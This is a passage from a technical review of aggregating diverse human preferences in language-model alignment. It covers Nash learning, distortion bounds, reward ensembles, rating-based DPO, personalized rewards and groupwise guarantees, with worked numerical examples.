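| Three rounds | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

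Updating the opponent clearly helped. But the researchers chose safety because it is a single, well-defined quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about populations with cyclic preferences. Gains in general ability were small. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average score on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

### How much average welfare can be lost

A policy that wins comparisons may leave people worse off on average than another policy would, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers a response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assign each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume people choose by the Bradley-Terry model, with reward gaps equal to s times the differences in utility. A larger s makes choices more predictable. A method's *distortion* is the highest possible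 average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

With unlimited data and large s, their bounds are roughly:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least s/2 | At least s/2 |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
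| Reward learning and DPO | At least s, at most a multiple of s² | Grows at least exponentially with s |

With a KL limit, the distortion of reward learning can be unbounded for a fixed s if developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently.

The proof for Nash learning is short. Someone's expected margin for one response over another is an S-shaped function of the difference in utility. For differences between 0 and 1, it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope t = s/2, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope c = (1 − e^(−s))/(1 + e^(−s)). It follows that, for utilities u and v,

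margin of u over v ≤ t·u − c·v

Let u be the utility of the Nash policy's response and v the utility of the best policy's response. The left side, averaged over people and responses, is at least zero because no policy beats the Nash policy. The Nash policy therefore achieves at least c/t of the best average utility. This share is 92% when s = 1, 76% when s = 2 and 39% when s = 5. The guarantee weakens as choices become more predictable, because they then carry less information about how much people care.

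An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows how a compromise can win comparisons and still do badly on average. Three equally common types of people have these rewards for summaries of different lengths:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

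DPO and Nash learning both favor the medium summary, DPO because it has the highest Borda score and Nash learning because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. Neither method picks the summary with the highest average reward. Giving each type its favorite summary would raise the average to 3, a much larger gain than developers could get from a better way of combining the labels. To do this, they would need to know which types exist and who belongs to each.

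### Why one label per person cannot reveal the types

If 50% of people choose A over B, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. One anonymous comparison per person gives the same data in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the related problem of distinguishing lasting differences among people from ties that a forced choice hides. A "no preference" option would help.

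Labeling more pairs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse. In another population, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but nobody in the first has B as their favorite, while a third of people in the second do.

**Three-way choices** distinguish these two populations even with one question per person. When people are asked to pick the best of A, B and C, half of the first population picks A and half picks C, while the second population splits equally among all three. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, best-of-three questions identify the distribution of tastes almost completely, under suitable assumptions about its structure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar argument for richer feedback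 in DPO.

**Two comparisons from the same person** also help. One label per person can't distinguish the earlier population, where 70% slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, from one where everyone prefers A by 0.05. If each person answers twice, with independent errors, both answers favor A 37% of the time in the divided population and 26% of the time in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of types when rewards are linear in known features and mild conditions hold.

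The extra comparison helps only if the method uses the fact that the same person gave both answers. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound of about s/2 still applies to reward learning and Nash learning when each person gives several comparisons, because both methods pool everyone's labels.

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels, which are pairs of labels from the same person, to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. They then adjust DPO's predicted probabilities to account for that variation. The correction is an approximation meant for moderate variation, and it overshoots in the 70/30 population. There, A wins 51% of comparisons, but the average reward gap alone predicts 9% and the corrected formula predicts 95%.

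DPO-style methods use data inefficiently even when every annotator's type is known. If one person of each type labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues' loss finds the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can learn from the other pairs and still be guaranteed to find that policy. With five types that each choose at random, all five would agree on only one pair in 16. Fitting a separate reward for each type avoids this waste but requires more training and storage.

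**Ratings** of how much better one response is than the other provide the missing information about strength. In the 70/30 population, accurate ratings would average to a gap of 2.3 in B's favor, even with only one rating per person. This works because averaging ratings preserves the size of each gap, while a comparison passes each gap through the S-shaped curve before averaging. The method requires people to use the rating scale in the same way.

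*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds rating gaps to DPO. One version adds a squared penalty for the difference between the implicit reward gap and the rated gap. For a unanimous pair with a rated gap of 2 and a rating variance of 1, the best-fitting implicit reward gap is about 2.11, whereas ordinary DPO has no finite best-fitting gap. Viano and colleagues also prove that, with accurate ratings, guarantees no longer depend exponentially on the range of rewards, as known guarantees for learning from comparisons alone do. In tests on three language models, their two main methods had the highest average win rates against the starting models. They suggest that a strong AI evaluator can supply accurate ratings, but its ratings may not reflect how strongly people feel.

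### Fitting several rewards

When each annotator supplies several labels, developers can fit a mixture of types. The usual procedure alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting a reward or policy for each type. Suppose two equally common types choose the longer response 80% and 20% of the time. An annotator who chooses it in their only comparison has an 80% chance of being the first type, and one who chooses it in four out of five comparisons has a 98% chance. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Developers also have to choose the number of types.

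*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits a weighted set of rewards, called an ensemble, without identifying the people who gave the preferences. It aims for *pairwise calibration*, which means that the share of rewards, by weight, that prefer A to B matches the share of people who do. For Condorcet's population, three equally weighted rewards, one for each ranking, match all three two-thirds majorities. No ensemble can match the 60/70/80 loop exactly, but three rewards can come within 3.3 percentage points on every pair.

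A small ensemble can be nearly calibrated. If we picked k people at random and used their true rewards, the expected squared error in each share would be at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 rewards therefore has a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known preference probabilities, so the researchers add rewards one at a time and train each on the remaining error.

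They tested this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets that have several labels per pair. Ensembles of two to four rewards matched the observed label shares better than any single deterministic reward could. A deterministic reward is a weak baseline because it predicts 0% or 100% for every pair. On a pair that splits 70–30, its squared error is at least 0.09, while a Bradley-Terry reward could predict 70% exactly. The result supports using several policies instead of one, but it doesn't show that an ensemble predicts disagreement better than an ordinary reward model.

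Invalid labels are a bigger problem for ensembles than for Nash learning. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but 20% of labels are random. A then wins 90% of comparisons, and a calibrated ensemble gives 10% of its weight to rewards that prefer B, though nobody does. Nash learning without a KL penalty would still always give A. In a loop, random labels don't change the lottery if they are equally common on every pair, because all the margins shrink in proportion, but they do change it if they are concentrated on some pairs. If half the labels for C against A in the 60/70/80 loop were random, the lottery would become 44% A, 33% B and 22% C. None of these methods can correct a bias that most annotators share, such as a liking for longer answers.

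### Personal rewards and group policies

Learning a separate reward for every user would require far more labels than most people will provide. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each person as a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes. It learns the prototypes from everyone's labels, so a new user's labels only have to determine a few weights.

They tested this on Reddit summaries, where a majority group preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Each new user supplied 10 comparisons:

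| Method | Accuracy for users in the training data | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Earlier personalized DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL | 92.8% | 91.6% |

This test is close to the easiest possible, since length was the only preference in the dataset and ten comparisons are plenty to tell which length someone likes. On a public dataset of human choices between generated images, PAL beat the best earlier method by about 2.5%.

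Developers may also know something about users from their settings or earlier conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to extend Nash learning to groups that developers define in advance and that may overlap. The method needs one comparison per person. It learns a policy that no fixed lottery beats by much within any group, so Nash learning's distortion bound holds for every group at once. If a group's members share a favorite response and the KL limit allows it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

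The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. The constants are also large. For one prompt with four responses and ten groups, the smallest containing 10% of users, a million comparisons guarantee only that no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than about 15 percentage points among that smallest group's users.

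The method did much better than this in an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured welfare with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the welfare that its best fixed lottery would provide, instead of 78%. The comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model by design, so real choices could give a smaller improvement.

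### Who chooses among the rewards?

Fitting several rewards leaves open which one should determine a given answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, combining them into one, letting users pick a policy, or choosing a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice may suit requests for story ideas, while a personal assistant should probably follow its user's stated preference. For highly contested questions, the researchers say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split. They also keep the ensemble small, partly because extreme personalization can reinforce people's biases.

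If everyone must get the same policy, developers have to combine the rewards into one number, and the labels limit how they can do this. Comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point, so adding a constant to one type's rewards shouldn't change the result. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums pass this test. The rule "choose the response that is best for the worst-off type" fails it:

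| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Response Y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| X, after adding 5 to type 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Y, after adding 5 to type 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The choice under the worst-off rule changes from Y to X even though nobody's preferences have changed. The average is higher for X both times. Developers who want to protect the worst-off type therefore need a zero point from outside the comparisons, such as how satisfied each type is with the model's current answers.
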